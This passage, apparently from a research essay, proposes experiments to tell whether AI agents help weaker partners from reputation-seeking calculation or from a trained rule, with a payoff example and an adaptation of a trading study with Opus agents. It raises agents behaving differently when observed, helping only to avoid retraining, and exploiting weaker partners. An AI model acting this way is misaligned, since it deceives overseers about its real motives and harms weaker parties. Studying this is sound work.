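| Later partners see the record and penalise help | Stops helping | Helps as before | May still help, as people in stories often do |
| The payoffs stay the same, but the setting is unlike any familiar game or story | Helps as before | Helps as before, if the rule is general | Changes unpredictably |
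| A version of the model from before its training in conduct takes its place | No clear prediction | Helps less | Helps about as much |

The experimenters could also vary the chance that later partners see the record. Suppose an agent loses 1 point by helping and gains 3 if a later partner sees that it helped. An agent that helps only when it expects to gain should refuse when the chance is 20% and help when it is 50%. An agent that follows a rule against neglecting the weak should help in both cases. The same test could show whether the training ozb proposes had taught an AI to calculate its gains or to follow a settled rule.

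A model may also doubt that its choice is private, since the experimenters can read everything it writes. If it expects its developer to reward it for being kind or retrain it if it is cruel, it has a reason to help even when no other player will know. Telling it that a choice is anonymous does not remove this reason, so some of the help that seems to come from a trained rule may still come from calculation.

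Project Deal could be adapted for the same purpose. The researchers could tell some Opus agents that their partner runs on a weaker model, and let later traders see the prices some of these agents charged. If the Opus agents offered weaker partners better terms only when later traders could see them, concern for reputation would be the most likely explanation. If they offered better terms in both cases, a trained rule or imitation would be more likely. If they charged partners more whenever they were told the partner was weaker, that disclosure would have made weaker agents easier to exploit.
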